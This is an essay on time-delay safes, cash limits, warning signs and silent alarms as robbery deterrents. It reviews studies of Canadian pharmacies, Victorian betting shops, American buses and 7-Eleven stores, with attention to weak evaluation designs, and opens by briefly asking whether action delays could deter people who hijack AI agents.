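# Time-delay safes, and whether delay can deter attackers of AI agents

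## How a time-delay safe works and what it is meant to prevent

A time-delay safe stays locked for a set number of minutes after someone enters the correct code, so even people who know the code have to wait. Banks, shops and pharmacies buy these safes to protect against robbery. They often combine them with a cash limit, which caps the money or drugs that staff can reach at once. *Safe Locks* (Peyronnet, 1975) deplored the lack of time-delay locks in European banks and recommended a law modelled on the American Bank Protection Act of 1968. Since 2015, several Canadian provinces have required pharmacies to have time-delay safes.

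AI agents are language models that act on a user's behalf through tools such as email, files or payments. Their designers can build in a similar delay by holding a requested action for a time before it is carried out. It is unclear whether this delay puts any pressure on an attacker who hijacks an agent remotely and does not have to wait at a counter.

### A hold-up with a delay in it

Suppose a man walks into a pharmacy shortly after it opens, shows a knife and demands the narcotics. The pharmacist enters the code for the safe. The lock accepts it and a small lamp starts to flash, but the door stays shut. The pharmacist tells the man that the safe is on a timer and that nobody in the building can speed it up. He can wait, but customers may come in and someone may already have called the police. Or he can leave, either with whatever he can grab from the shelves or with nothing. If he waits,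 a tone sounds at the end of the delay, and the pharmacist then has a short time to enter the code again to open the safe.

American Security's *Advanced Access Control Features*, a guide to one make of digital safe lock, describes the lamp, the tone and the second code. American Security explains that staff can cooperate with a robber and the robber still has to wait. Much of the appeal for an employer is that staff don't have to refuse anything or play for time. The company expects robbers to give up because they are too impatient to wait for long.

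Without a delay, a robbery can be over in less time than a time-delay safe takes to open. The Alberta College of Pharmacy (ACP) describes a hold-up that lasted about three minutes, in which one of the robbers swept everything he could reach into a bag. According to *Time-delay Safes in Community Pharmacies* (2023), a guide from the Ontario Pharmacists Association (OPA), the average pharmacy robbery takes less than two minutes and some take less than 35 seconds. A five-minute wait for the safe to open would more than triple that average.

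Delay settings vary. *Holdup Delay Locks* (Dunckel, 1988) gives a range of 4 to 30 minutes for combination locks, with 15 the usual choice. Once the delay ends, the user has 2 to 3 minutes to make the final turn of the dial before having to start again. American Security's electronic lock can be set from 1 to 99 minutes, though 10 or 15 is typical, and Canadian pharmacy rules set a minimum of 5. The pharmacy figure is probably lower because a dispensary may need narcotics for the next customer, whereas a bank can plan its vault openings. Two managers whose advice appears in the Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Effectively Integrating a Time-Delayed Safe into Your Pharmacy's Workflow* suggest entering the code at the start of a prescription and doing the computer entry and clinical checks while the timer runs. Staff can then use the delay for work they had to do anyway, which a robber cannot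 do.

### Other locks, and the money outside the safe

A time-delay lock differs from a time lock, which nobody can open until a preset hour. According to the lock manufacturer ASSA ABLOY, a time lock sets the period during which the unit will not open, while a time-delay lock starts counting when someone turns the key. A time lock protects a vault overnight, even from a gang that is holding the manager and knows the combination. It gives no protection during business hours, when staff need to open the vault, so the business relies on the time-delay lock then.

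A drop safe lets a clerk put money in, usually through a slot, but not take it out freely. Andy_Z (2001), in *Time Delay Locks*, a thread on a bankers' forum, recalled a variant from a job at a 7-Eleven convenience store, where clerks loaded surplus cash into the safe in tubes and could press a button to get money back. Drop safes support a cash limit, the rule that staff keep a small float in the till and put the rest out of reach. Dunckel suggested a similar division with two safes, a convenient one for ordinary use and another with a delay, kept out of the public's sight.

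Many locks also have a way to bypass the delay. dormakaba's *Time Delay Override with Combination* describes a series of locks on which a user may have permission to open the safe without waiting. In a hold-up, an armed robber can force a clerk to use that permission, and a robber who merely suspects that it exists has a reason to stay and make threats. Staff are better off if they can truthfully say that they cannot shorten the wait. American Security's lock has a more limited bypass for armoured-car couriers, who bring their own code. A member of staff must still enter a valid code as well, and a clerk without the courier's code cannot skip the delay. The rules in the Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Time-Delayed Safes* prohibit override codes, keys and every other method of bypassing the delay.

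Pharmacies that are required to have time-delay safes don't always maintain the delay. Investigations described in the Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Practice Insight* found override codes in use, delays of less than five minutes, safe doors left open and missing signs, in some cases after managers had signed declarations that everything was in order. David Green, an Edmonton detective quoted in ACP's *An effective deterrent* (2022), had also seen safes left open, and said that a safe in that state is "a cupboard". Dunckel warned in 1988 that if staff are inattentive, anyone can get into the safe during the grace period. A robber who has watched the opening routine can time the robbery for that period, when staff have already waited out the delay.

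### Why there is a sign on the door

Ontario requires a sign at every public entrance as well as near the dispensary. According to the Ontario College of Pharmacists' *How do time-delayed safes make pharmacies safer?*, the aim is to keep thieves from entering at all. A robber who learns about the delay only at the counter has already drawn his weapon and frightened the staff, so the delay can only disrupt the rest of his plan.

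*Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997) gives an example of what happens when offenders do not know about a defence. Manufacturers had begun to fit car radios with a security code that made them useless in another vehicle. Thieves could not always tell which radios had the code, so they went on stealing radios that they could not use. The remedy was a continuously blinking light on the radio, which let thieves see that it was coded before they broke the car window.

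Dunckel approved of advertising the lock but advised staff to give no clues about the length of the delay. A robber who knows there is a wait, but not whether it is five minutes or thirty, cannot plan around it.

### Effort, risk and reward

Time-delay safes are a form of what criminologists call situational crime prevention, which means reducing crime by changing the setting so that an offence takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. The approach grew out of work at the British Home Office in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers there found that whether a boy ran away from a training school seemed to depend more on how the school was run than on his personality or background. They reasoned that if opportunity mattered that much inside an institution, it might also matter for everyday crime. Under Clarke's definition of situational crime prevention, measures must target a highly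 specific kind of crime and change the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible.

The usual classification has 25 techniques in five groups, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* sets them out with examples:

- **Increase the effort:** steering column locks, anti-robbery screens.
- **Increase the risks:** burglar alarms, two clerks in a convenience store.
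- **Reduce the rewards:** removable car radios, pre-paid cards for pay phones.
- **Reduce provocations:** efficient queues, separate enclosures for rival football fans.
- **Remove excuses:** "No Parking" signs, roadside displays of a driver's speed.

Cornish and Clarke (2003) later added the group on provocations in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, in reply to Richard Wortley's argument that a situation can create the motive for a crime as well as the chance to commit it. They accepted the techniques but kept as their standard case an offender who arrives ready to offend and weighs risk, effort and reward. An armed robber who has chosen a pharmacy in advance fits that description closely, so the first three groups matter most here.

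A time-delay lock is a form of target hardening, which means making a target physically harder or slower to attack. It raises both the effort and the risk of a robbery. Clarke pointed out that a measure that delays the offender also increases his chance of arrest, so the categories of effort and risk overlap. A cash limit reduces the reward. If the till holds $100 and $3,000 is behind a delay, a robber in a hurry has to decide whether to commit a serious crime for $100.

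The cash limit and the time-delay safe can also fail separately. The safe's lock makes no difference to a robber who is content with $100, because he never asks for the safe to be opened. If a robber is willing to wait and nobody comes, he gets the $3,000 despite the cash limit. When a shop installs a time-delay safe and moves most of its cash into it on the same day, a later fall in robberies could be due to the wait, the small amount of cash in the till, or both.

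Delay may also provoke some robbers to violence, so the provocations group is relevant here too. Jakleen Abdelmalak, a pharmacist in Mississauga, argued in insauga's *New safes meant to prevent drug robberies won't stop everyone* that some robbers will not mind waiting five or ten minutes, and that staff could then be in more danger. The worry is reasonable, since staff have to share a room with an armed man during the wait. Clarke records escalation in another setting, where attackers set petrol fires at New York subway token booths after the transit system had made the booths bullet-proof. OPA reports that the Edmonton police have not found that time-delay safes make robberies more violent. The police are judging from cases they have handled, though, and robbers who would react badly to a delay may be rare enough to go unnoticed for years.

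### Deterrence, interruption and displacement

A delay can deter an attacker from attempting a theft, as when he reads the sign and leaves. It can also interrupt a theft he has started, as when the police arrive during the wait or he loses his nerve. Green claimed both effects for time-delay safes. He expected most robbers who knew about the wait to stay away, and said that in most cases those who did come gave up and left.

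A time-delay lock can lead to a robber's arrest only if somebody knows that a robbery is going on. American Security's lock can send a silent alert if the owner connects it to an alarm system. A clerk triggers the alert by entering the code with the last digit one too high or one too low. The lock then behaves as if the code were correct, so the robber sees nothing unusual, and the delay gives the police time to respond to the alarm. In an empty building with no alarm, a thief can wait out a fifteen-minute delay.

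Displacement means that offenders move to another target, place, method or crime instead of stopping. If every robber who avoided a pharmacy with a safe robbed the one across the road, the safe would protect its owner without reducing the number of robberies in the town. Clarke cites Hesseling's review of 55 studies that looked for displacement, of which 22 found none and the others found that only some of the crime had moved. He also cites Barr and Pease's caution that displaced crime may be spread too thinly over other places and offences for any study to detect.

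How widely a measure applies seems to matter. When Britain required steering column locks only on new cars, thieves turned to older ones, where they could keep practising and teaching beginners. Thefts fell and stayed down in West Germany, which required the locks on every car on the road. Similarly, a rule requiring time-delay safes in all of a province's pharmacies should leave robbers fewer easy alternatives than one chain's decision to buy them. Crime sometimes also falls at places without the measure, because offenders overestimate how far it extends. Clarke calls this diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement.

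### Why a fall in robberies is weak evidence

Unlike an interrupted robbery, a deterred one leaves no witnesses or police report, so the evidence for deterrence has to come from counting the robberies that still happen. The simplest way is to compare the number of robberies before and after the safes were introduced. *Assessing Responses to Problems*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, explains why such a comparison can show that a problem shrank without establishing the cause.

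Robberies may have been falling already. In one of the guide's examples, four years of figures show that thefts from vehicles began to fall a year before cameras were installed, although a comparison of only two years makes the cameras look effective.

A return to normal after a peak can produce the same illusion. Suppose a city's pharmacies have between 20 and 45 robberies a year, with an average of 30. After a year with 45, the regulator requires time-delay safes, and there are 30 robberies the next year. Robberies have fallen by a third, but the safes may not have contributed. This timing is typical because people buy protection when things are bad. *Benefit-Cost Analysis in Policing Research* notes that when a crime spike prompts a change in police tactics, the later figures combine any true effect with a return to the average. Alberta's regulator adopted its safe rule after eighteen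 months of rising pharmacy robberies in Edmonton and Calgary.

Time-delay safes are also hard to evaluate because robbery victims often adopt several security measures at once, sensible as that is. After the three-minute hold-up that ACP describes, the pharmacist ordered a time-delay safe the next day, put up signs, upgraded the cameras and installed a panic alarm. She later began locking the inner door towards evening and admitting only people her staff recognised. If nobody robs her again, we won't be able to tell from robbery counts which of these steps was responsible.

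The same weaknesses can hide a success. If robberies were rising steeply and the safes stopped the rise, the two totals will look alike and the safes will seem useless. Robbers can also react to publicity, so a fall that starts after a regulator announces the safes but before anyone installs them may be a real effect. The guide advises treating publicity as part of the measure.

Collecting figures over a long period deals with some of this. The guide recommends 36 monthly counts before the change and 36 after, rather than three annual counts for each period, because monthly counts show the earlier trend and the ordinary ups and downs. A comparison group of similar premises that did not get the safes helps with the rest, since a general fall in crime would appear there too. Eck, a criminologist, has argued that in some common circumstances a weak design is more useful than a very strong one.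 That is surely right for a shop owner, who has little need to know why the robberies stopped if they do not come back. But anyone who wants to use delay elsewhere, against a different kind of attacker, does need to know why they stopped.

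## Betting shops in Victoria, 1979 to 1989

During the 1980s the Totalizator Agency Board (TAB), a state agency in Victoria, Australia, ran all betting away from the racecourse and had about 430 outlets. These outlets had 40 robberies in 1979 and 14 in 1988, while robberies of banks and other businesses generally rose. Clarke and McGrath (1990), in *Cash Reduction and Robbery Prevention in Australian Betting Shops*, cautiously attributed the fall to changes in how the shops kept their cash.

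Clarke and McGrath noticed the fall while studying armed robbery across the state in 1989, and the TAB's security manager then suggested that the cash measures had caused it. That order of events calls for some caution, because in any list of robbery targets a few will do better than the rest by luck, and someone in the business can usually name a measure introduced at about the right time.

### The three measures

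A typical betting shop was a single room of about 20 by 40 feet, with a customer entrance at the front, a staff entrance at the rear and four or five positions where clerks took bets. In late 1980 the TAB introduced a cash box with a time lock, within easy reach of the selling staff. In late 1981 it capped the cash in each selling drawer at A$500, and it later adjusted this limit to suit the shop's cash flow. In late 1987 it fitted the main safes with adjustable time locks. All offices except those in very low-risk country areas had these measures, and notices at the entrances advertised them.

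Clarke and McGrath write "time lock" throughout and do not describe the mechanism, so the boxes may have had time-delay locks. A shop that pays out winnings all afternoon needs access to its reserve, which suggests a time-delay lock, but staff may also have left the boxes shut until closing. Either way, the box both limited the cash in the drawer and kept the rest behind a timed lock that a hurried robber could not open, so the two effects are indistinguishable in the Victorian figures.

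### The yearly counts

Clarke and McGrath took their counts from the records of the Victoria Police Armed Robbery Squad. The TAB does not publish the amounts stolen, so they converted its average loss per robbery to an index in which 1979 is 100.

| Year | Betting shops | Banks | All commercial premises | Average taken from betting shops (1979 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 40 | 35 | 303 | 100 |
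| 1980 | 47 | 44 | 343 | 45 |
| 1981 | 20 | 40 | 273 | 25 |
| 1982 | 16 | 60 | 304 | 28 |
| 1983 | 11 | 104 | 400 | 23 |
| 1984 | 14 | 96 | 295 | 93 |
| 1985 | 16 | 86 | 324 | 39 |
| 1986 | 10 | 81 | 400 | 18 |
| 1987 | 28 | 129 | 437 | 119 |
| 1988 | 14 | 61 | 262 | 91 |
| 1989 (first half) | 1 | 22 | 115 | 0 |

The commercial totals include banks and betting shops but count only robberies with a firearm, while the first two columns also count robberies with other weapons. The fall is not in doubt, because the police and the TAB's own security department counted similar numbers of betting-shop robberies from 1979 to 1988 (216 and 225), and the number of outlets hardly changed.

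In 1979 there were about 94 robberies per 1,000 betting shops. Clarke, Field and McGrath (1991), in *Target Hardening of Banks in Australia and Displacement of Robberies*, put the rate for banks that year at 19 per 1,000. By 1988 the two rates were almost equal, at 32 for betting shops and 33 for banks.

### The cash boxes and the fall of 1981

The evidence is strongest for the cash boxes. In 1981, when the shops had the boxes but for most of the year no drawer limit, robberies fell by 57%, from 47 to 20. Robberies also fell by 20% across all commercial premises and by 9% at banks. If betting shop robberies had fallen only as much as the commercial total, there would have been about 37. The next two years are stronger evidence than the drop itself. By 1983 bank robberies had more than doubled and the commercial total had risen to 400, while betting shop robberies had fallen to 11.

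The 47 robberies of 1980, however, came at the top of a steep rise. Bonney (1977), in *Armed Robbery*, counted 4 robberies of Victorian TABs in 1975 and 13 in 1976. If 1979 and 1980 were exceptional years, robberies might have fallen somewhat without any boxes. But a return to normal would not explain why TAB robberies then stayed at 20 or below for six years while bank robberies reached more than three times Bonney's figure for 1976.

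The boxes explain the fall in the amounts stolen less well. The index dropped from 100 to 45 in 1980, but the boxes arrived only late that year. They could account for the further fall to 25 in 1981, but hardly for the larger fall in 1980. The TAB may also have been changing other things. Barry Weston, a bank security executive, wrote in Challinger's *Armed Robbery* (1989), a collection of seminar papers, that the TAB had started a robbery protection programme after a killing at one of its branches in the late 1960s and was still running it two decades later.

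### The drawer limit and two years of large hauls

The TAB limited the cash in drawers a year after the boxes came into use, so the cap's effect can't be cleanly separated from theirs. Robberies fell by a further nine over the next two years. The cap should have had its most direct effect on the average haul, because it left less cash within reach, but the average went from 25 to 28 and then to 23. Clerks may already have been putting most of their takings into the boxes.

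Some robbers were content with small sums anyway. In a paper in Challinger, Detective Chief Inspector Brendon Cole described a man called Ray who held up TABs around Port Melbourne in 1983 with a toy pistol. Ray took very little money and bet it at another TAB. A court released him on a bond, and in 1984 he carried out two more attacks with a real pistol.

In 1984 the average haul jumped to 93, with little change in the number of robberies. It reached 119 in 1987, when robberies nearly tripled. Clarke and McGrath call the first rise unexplained and do not discuss the second. Their other figures allow a rough conversion back into dollars. Losses for 1981 to 1986 totalled A$157,064, or about A$1,800 for each of the 87 robberies. On that scale, the average haul was about A$4,400 in 1984 and A$5,700 in 1987.

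Five drawers at the original limit hold A$2,500. Some shops may have had higher limits or ignored their limits, and with only 14 robberies in 1984, one very large haul could have raised that year's average. Robbers may also have learned to go for the main safes, which had no time locks until late 1987. That would explain why the TAB fitted the locks then.

### The main safes and the fall of 1988

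Robberies of betting shops halved in 1988, the first full year with the new locks on the main safes. But bank robberies fell by 53% that year, and robberies of all commercial premises fell by 40%. Clarke and McGrath accept that the drop in betting shop robberies may partly reflect this general decline.

Clarke and colleagues considered what caused that decline. The police believed they had caught several highly active bank robbers, one of whom faced 18 charges, and they had cracked down on known robbers after the murder of two policemen in 1988. Arrests did not seem to explain the whole decline, because robberies also fell at convenience stores and petrol stations, which bank robbers generally avoid. Banks are also an awkward comparison because they were adding security throughout the decade, including time-delay locks and bullet-proof screens, so their robberies do not show what would have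 happened without such measures.

The timing also weakens the case for the safes. Cole's figures show 30 TAB robberies in the police year 1986–87 and 17 in 1987–88, while the calendar years 1986 and 1987 had 38 in total. If the police year ran from July to June and both sets of records count robberies the same way, no more than eight took place in the second half of 1987. Most of that year's wave had therefore passed before the TAB fitted the new locks. By the same arithmetic, at least nine robberies took place in the first half of 1988, with the locks in place, and at most five in the second half.

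There was one robbery in the first half of 1989, and it yielded A$5. Clarke and McGrath suggest that news of the safes took some time to reach criminals, which would fit the decline during 1988. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The 1988 rate implies seven robberies in six months, and if robberies happened independently of one another, the probability of one or none would be below 1%. If the expected number is lowered to five to allow for the continuing fall in bank robberies, the probability is about 4%.

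Robberies are not independent, though. One man like Ray can commit several of a year's robberies, so a single arrest can lower the count by several. Robberies in Victoria also tended to be more frequent late in the year, so a first-half count understates the rate for the whole year. The low figure is good evidence that fewer people were trying to rob betting shops, but it doesn't show whether the safes had deterred them or the police had arrested them.

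A later robbery shows how a time-delay safe can fail. Bayside News (2016) reported that two men held up the TAB in Parkdale, a Melbourne suburb, as a man was locking up for the night. They made him turn off the alarm, bound his hands and feet, and smashed the phones while they waited for the safe's timer to run out. They took $15,000 from the safe. The wait carried little risk for them because the shop was closed and the alarm was off.

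### Whether the boxes paid for themselves

Clarke and McGrath estimated that, without the cash boxes, robbers would have taken A$771,209 from 1981 to 1986. The actual loss was A$157,064, which is A$614,145 less. Fitting the boxes in about 400 premises cost A$360,000, so the net saving was A$254,145. *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Crime Prevention* (Chisholm 2000) restated the result as a benefit of $1.71 for every dollar spent.

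The estimate assumes that betting-shop robberies would otherwise have followed the same trend as robberies of all other premises. It also assumes that the average haul would have stayed at its 1979–80 level, which is harder to accept because the average had more than halved by 1980. Using the 1980 average instead lowers the expected loss to between A$480,000 and A$495,000, depending on how the two earlier years are averaged. By the end of 1986, the boxes would then have saved A$20,000 to A$40,000 less than they cost.

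Some of Clarke and McGrath's other choices make the boxes look more effective. They credit the boxes with whatever the drawer limit achieved, and their calculation ends just before 1987, when betting shops seem to have lost about as much as in the previous six years together, judging by the number of robberies multiplied by the average haul. Other choices understate the savings. They counted only stolen cash, leaving out injuries, distress and police time, and they seem to have made no allowance for inflation, which would have raised the expected loss. They call the calculation crude. It is reasonable evidence that the boxes came close to paying for themselves in cash alone, but the figure of a quarter of a million dollars should not be taken literally.

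### Where the robbers may have gone

Clarke and McGrath could not directly test whether the men who gave up on betting shops robbed other premises instead. They cite interviews in which Australian robbers said they would turn to other targets. Nugent, Burns and colleagues (1989), in *Armed Robbery from an Offender's Perspective*, found that this was the most common response to a time-delay lock, although only three of their 110 interviewees had switched targets before the robbery they described.

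Clarke and McGrath set these statements against Clarke's failure to find any sign of displacement between banks and other premises in Victoria. Clarke and colleagues, who later published the test, reasoned that if robbers were leaving banks for other targets, robberies elsewhere should rise when bank robberies fell, either at once or within the following year. They checked quarterly figures, allowing for the season and for the past course of each kind of robbery. Mostly they found no relationship, or found that different kinds of robbery rose and fell together. The one exception was a barely significant sign that robberies of service stations, motels and pharmacies rose two quarters after bank robberies fell. It appeared only when they removed some of the other time lags from the model, so it may well be due to chance.

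The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Strategies for preventing armed robbery* (2009) was more pessimistic about more recent years, because the proportion of armed robberies at pharmacies had fallen while the proportion at service stations had risen. But these proportions can shift without any robber changing target.

Clarke and colleagues tested whether robbers moved away from banks, but not whether they moved from betting shops to banks. Bank robberies rose from 40 in 1981 to 104 in 1983, and if former betting-shop robbers contributed to the rise, the contrast between the two columns overstates what the boxes achieved. They could not have accounted for all of it, since betting shops had only about 30 fewer robberies a year than in 1980, while banks had 64 more than in 1981. The timing also fits poorly. The largest drop at betting shops came in 1981, when robberies of banks and other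 businesses were also falling, and a robber who needed money is unlikely to have waited a year before trying somewhere else.

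## Cash limits, warning signs and silent alarms in American shops and buses

The robbery counts from Victoria's betting shops do not distinguish the effect of less cash from that of a timed lock. American bus companies took a simpler step in the late 1960s. They required passengers to drop the exact fare into a locked box, and drivers stopped carrying change. A robber could no longer get money by threatening the driver, and waiting would not help.

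### Exact fares on buses

Gray (1971), in *Robbery and Assault of Bus Drivers*, reported that robberies and assaults of American bus drivers increased fivefold between 1963 and 1968. Washington, D.C., introduced exact fares in mid-1968, after one driver was shot and another was murdered eight days later. New York followed in August 1969. Chaiken, Lawless and Stevenson (1974), in *The Impact of Police Activity on Crime*, found that bus robberies in New York rose from almost none in early 1968 to 67 a month just before the change, and never exceeded seven a month afterwards.

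Chaiken and colleagues also cite a Stanford Research Institute study of 15 cities, where monthly bus robberies fell by 98% on average. The study's "before" periods lasted only one to six months and may have been close to a peak in robberies, but a return to normal levels could hardly explain so large a drop in so many cities. Assaults on drivers continued, which suggests that buses had not simply become safer.

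Subway robberies in New York had been growing at 46% a year before exact fares and grew at 92% a year afterwards. Police officers who questioned arrested robbers were sure that the men had moved from other targets. Chaiken and colleagues suggested that some subway robbers had switched to buses in 1968 and gone back when there was little money left to steal on buses. They fitted a trend to subway robberies from 1965 to 1971, leaving out the period of frequent bus robberies, and found steady growth of about 56% a year. Subway robberies ran below this trend while bus robberies were frequent.

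Chaiken and colleagues got practically the same trend line from the figures before 1968 alone, so the later figures were not close to the line merely because it had been fitted partly to them. Displacement also accounted for only part of the fall in bus robberies, since the rise in subway robberies was a fraction of that fall. Bus and subway robberies combined had been above the trend while bus robberies were common, so the easy money on buses had probably encouraged some robberies that would not otherwise have taken place.

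### The 7-Eleven experiment

Shops need cash to give change, so they can keep less of it in the till but can't easily remove it all. In *Robbery Deterrence*, Crow and Bull (1975) tested a package of measures, including keeping less cash on hand, in 120 Southern California 7-Eleven stores. Three members of their research team were former armed robbers. Pairs of researchers visited stores at night and rated how attractive each one would be to a robber.

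Crow and Bull sorted the stores by these ratings and by the number of robberies in January to August 1974, then divided them into two closely matched groups of 60. A manager from Southland, 7-Eleven's parent company, tossed a coin to decide which group would get the measures. Because the groups were matched on past robberies, a return to normal after a bad year should have lowered robberies equally in both.

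The treated stores put up four signs. Two were requests for small bills and exact change. The others stated that the register held less than $35 at night and that the clerk could not open the safe. Staff took down advertisements that blocked the view through the windows. Clerks learned to greet everyone who came in, look out for people watching the store and put large bills straight into the drop safe. Because staff turnover was high, the researchers had to keep training new people, but they reached 79% of those who worked in the treated stores and a few reserve stores. The stores never did most of the recommended building work. For example, they installed new outside lighting in two of the 58 cases where the researchers recommended it.

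From January to August 1975 there were 40 robberies in the treated stores and 57 in the others, so the treated stores had 30% fewer. Crow and Bull calculated a 2% probability that this result would arise by chance. Motoyama, Rubenstein and Hartjens (1980) found an error in the calculation in *Robbery Deterrence*, a review that has the same title as the original report. Crow and Bull had calculated the probability that exactly 57 of the 97 robberies would fall in the untreated group. Any exact number is improbable, and even 49, one of the two most likely, has a probability of only about 8%. They needed the probability of 57 or more, which Motoyama and colleagues calculated as 5.2%.

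The same method can be applied to Crow and Bull's figures for stores with different histories:

| Robberies in January–August 1974 | Treated stores, 1975 | Untreated stores, 1975 | Probability of a result at least this favourable by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 14 | 42% |
| One | 12 | 17 | 23% |
| Two or more | 16 | 26 | 8% |
| All stores | 40 | 57 | 5% |

Motoyama and colleagues accepted only the conclusion about frequently robbed stores as statistically supported, but by this calculation even that result is not significant at the usual 5% level. The difference is much larger among frequently robbed stores that the researchers had also rated as attractive to robbers, with 5 robberies in the treated group and 18 in the other. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance is about 0.5%, but Crow and Bull singled out these stores after seeing the results. All of these probabilities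 also assume, unrealistically, that robberies are independent. The package probably prevented some robberies at the stores most attractive to robbers, but the experiment is weaker evidence than one would expect from its design.

Crow and Bull's study is even weaker evidence for cash limits. Robbers took about $100 on average in both groups, although the signs said the register held less than $35. According to Crow and Bull, many clerks kept a hidden reserve near the till, and stores still held far more cash than necessary. If the prospect of less money deterred robbers, it was probably because they believed the signs, but the clear windows or the clerk's greeting may equally have deterred them. Crow and Bull wrote that the effect of reduced cash on the number of robberies was unknown and needed a rigorous test.

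### The $100 threshold

Later interviews gave some support to the idea that robbers care about the size of the haul. Clarke and McGrath cite a paper by Scott and colleagues, who reported that 7-Eleven halved its average loss per robbery between 1975 and 1980. The largest reduction came between 1978 and 1981, when the average fell below US$100. Most of the robbers interviewed said they would not take the risk for less than that.

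This is evidence of what robbers said they would do. A robber also has to decide before he knows what is in the till, so a store that keeps $40 but looks as if it keeps $400 gets no deterrent benefit from its cash limit. The threshold is also dated, since $100 bought far more in 1980 than it does now.

Crow and Bull's regional figures are a reason not to expect too much from a modest reduction in cash. Robbers took an average of $123 from stores in 7-Eleven's Western Division, about a fifth less than the national average of $154, which Crow and Bull attributed to earlier campaigns to reduce cash. Yet in 1974 the division had 1.17 robberies per store, against 0.92 nationally. Regions differ in many other ways, and $123 is still above the threshold that the robbers named, so these figures do not refute what the robbers said.

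7-Eleven made cash control part of a national programme. D Magazine describes an earlier pilot in San Diego in which robberies fell by nearly 40% within a year. Security Management (1998) reports that two decades of security measures had helped reduce robberies across the chain by 70%, and that the average loss was $37. The company had combined cash control with better visibility and staff training throughout, so the long decline cannot be credited to cash control alone.

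### Signs about safes in Florida

Hunter, however, found that convenience stores in Florida were no less likely to be robbed if they had signs saying that they used a drop safe or a time-release safe and that the clerk could reach only limited funds. Clarke and McGrath summarise this finding from Hunter's 1988 conference paper.

Owners may have put up the signs because their stores had already been robbed. If so, stores with signs would have started with a higher robbery rate, and an average rate afterwards could be an improvement. To test this, researchers would need to know when each sign went up and how many robberies the store had before then. Crow and Bull avoided this problem by tossing a coin to decide which stores got signs, but they introduced other measures at the same time.

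Robbers may also have doubted the signs. Crow and Bull warned against bluffing for this reason. Where staff turnover is high, a friendly customer can soon learn from a clerk that the safe does open. A robber who has learned this in one store may then beat a clerk elsewhere who truthfully says the safe won't open. To test this explanation, researchers would have to check whether the signs were accurate and ask robbers whether they believed them.

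A third possibility is that most robbers wanted only the money in the till. Crow and Bull interviewed the victims of 51 robberies and found that the robber demanded money from the safe in only a quarter of them. A sign about the safe would not have deterred the other robbers, though a sign about limited funds should have, unless they were content with a small sum.

Other features of a store may matter more. La Vigne (1994) cites a survey by Swanson in which convenience store robbers listed the conditions they looked for, including a remote area (45%), a single clerk on duty (32%), no customers (32%) and easy access or getaway (25%). All of these help a robber finish quickly without being caught.

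Hunter's result, as Clarke and McGrath report it, does not show which of these explanations is right. It resembles a less noticed result from California. Before their experiment, Crow and Bull rated stores on 22 features, including how visible the drop safe was and whether a sign said that staff could not open it. Individually, the ratings had very weak and mostly insignificant correlations with past robberies. Californian owners may also have put up signs because they had been robbed, so the two weak results together do not prove that signs are useless. The Florida signs covered both drop safes and time-release safes, so Hunter's result cannot show whether a warning about a wait worked better than one about inaccessible cash.

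### Silent alarms in Nashville

Police rarely interrupted the 7-Eleven robberies because the robbers were so quick. Victims estimated that a robbery lasted two and a half minutes, and when former robbers timed the walk from the till to a likely getaway car, half of the walks took 17 seconds or less. A silent alarm can give police a better chance of interrupting a robbery, without changing the reward or the time the robbery takes.

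*Program Evaluation Research* (Schnelle, Kirchner and colleagues, 1979) tested such an alarm in 48 stores in Nashville, Tennessee. A small transmitter in the cash drawer held bait money in a clip. When anyone removed the money, the transmitter sent a recorded message with the store's location to police headquarters and to a team of four unmarked cars. The team patrolled the area from 3 p.m. to 11 p.m., Tuesday to Saturday. Police installed the alarms in 20 stores in one part of the city for six months, then removed them and installed alarms in 28 stores elsewhere for eleven months.

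The alarms did help police catch robbers. Officers made an arrest on the scene in 60% of robberies in the first group of stores and 20% in the second, with twelve such arrests in all. Elsewhere in Nashville they seem to have made only four in the whole of 1976. Nobody was injured during the arrests. But robberies did not fall while the alarms were in place:

| Average armed robberies per month | Before the alarms | With the alarms | After removal |
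|---|---|---|---|
| First group (20 stores) | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Second group (28 stores) | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The increase in the first group came from a single month with seven robberies. Each group had only about 15 robberies while the alarms were operating, so Schnelle and colleagues could have missed a modest deterrent effect. There were fewer robberies after the alarms were removed, perhaps because news of the arrests spread slowly, but robberies were also declining elsewhere in the city.

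The most likely reason the alarms did not deter robbers is that robbers did not know about them. The police did not advertise the alarms and told the patrol team not to watch particular stores. Word could have got out, since the staff knew and officers answered 30 real alarms and 23 false ones. But a robber choosing a store would normally have seen nothing to suggest that his chance of arrest had risen.

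Visible police deterred offenders on the New York subway, which the risk in Nashville had not done. In 1965 the city more than doubled its transit police force and put a uniformed officer on nearly every train and in nearly every station from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. Chaiken and colleagues found that serious crime fell by about two thirds during those hours. It also fell during the day, when there were no extra officers. Daytime robberies took about eight months to return to their earlier level, apparently because offenders were slow to learn which hours had the extra patrols.

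An exact-fare box also makes it obvious before a robbery begins that there is little to gain. A sign like those at pharmacies could similarly warn robbers that a time-delay safe would slow them down. A silent alarm does little to deter robbers unless they know that it may be there. In Nashville, the alarm also went off only when someone took the bait money, when the robbery was nearly over. Apart from six cases in which equipment failed, the robbers who escaped did so because the police arrived too late. Entering the silent alarm code on a time-delay lock at the start of the wait would give officers far more time to arrive.

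### The systematic review

The College of Policing's *Crime prevention through environmental design* (2017) summarises a systematic review of 26 American studies of shop robbery, all from before 2000. The measures tested included cash limits, better lighting, staff training, guards and alarms. Robberies fell by an average of 30% in the 16 studies that had a comparable area or period.

The results behind that average varied widely. All the programmes that combined several measures reported reductions, from 30% to 84%. Results for single measures ranged from an 83% fall to a 91% rise, and those for local laws requiring shops to adopt security measures ranged from a 65% fall to a 130% rise. Most of the studies were poorly designed, often without a suitable comparison group to show whether a fall was just a return to normal, so the 30% average may well overstate what the measures achieved.

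The original reviewers, Casteel and Peek-Asa, nevertheless judged the approach effective in *Effectiveness of Crime Prevention Through Environmental Design (CPTED) in Reducing Robberies* (2000). The College of Policing was much more doubtful. It rated the evidence as low quality and the overall effect as no impact, with some studies suggesting a decrease. The College's caution about the size of the effect seems right, but "no impact" is too strong a conclusion to draw from weak studies that mostly point towards fewer robberies.

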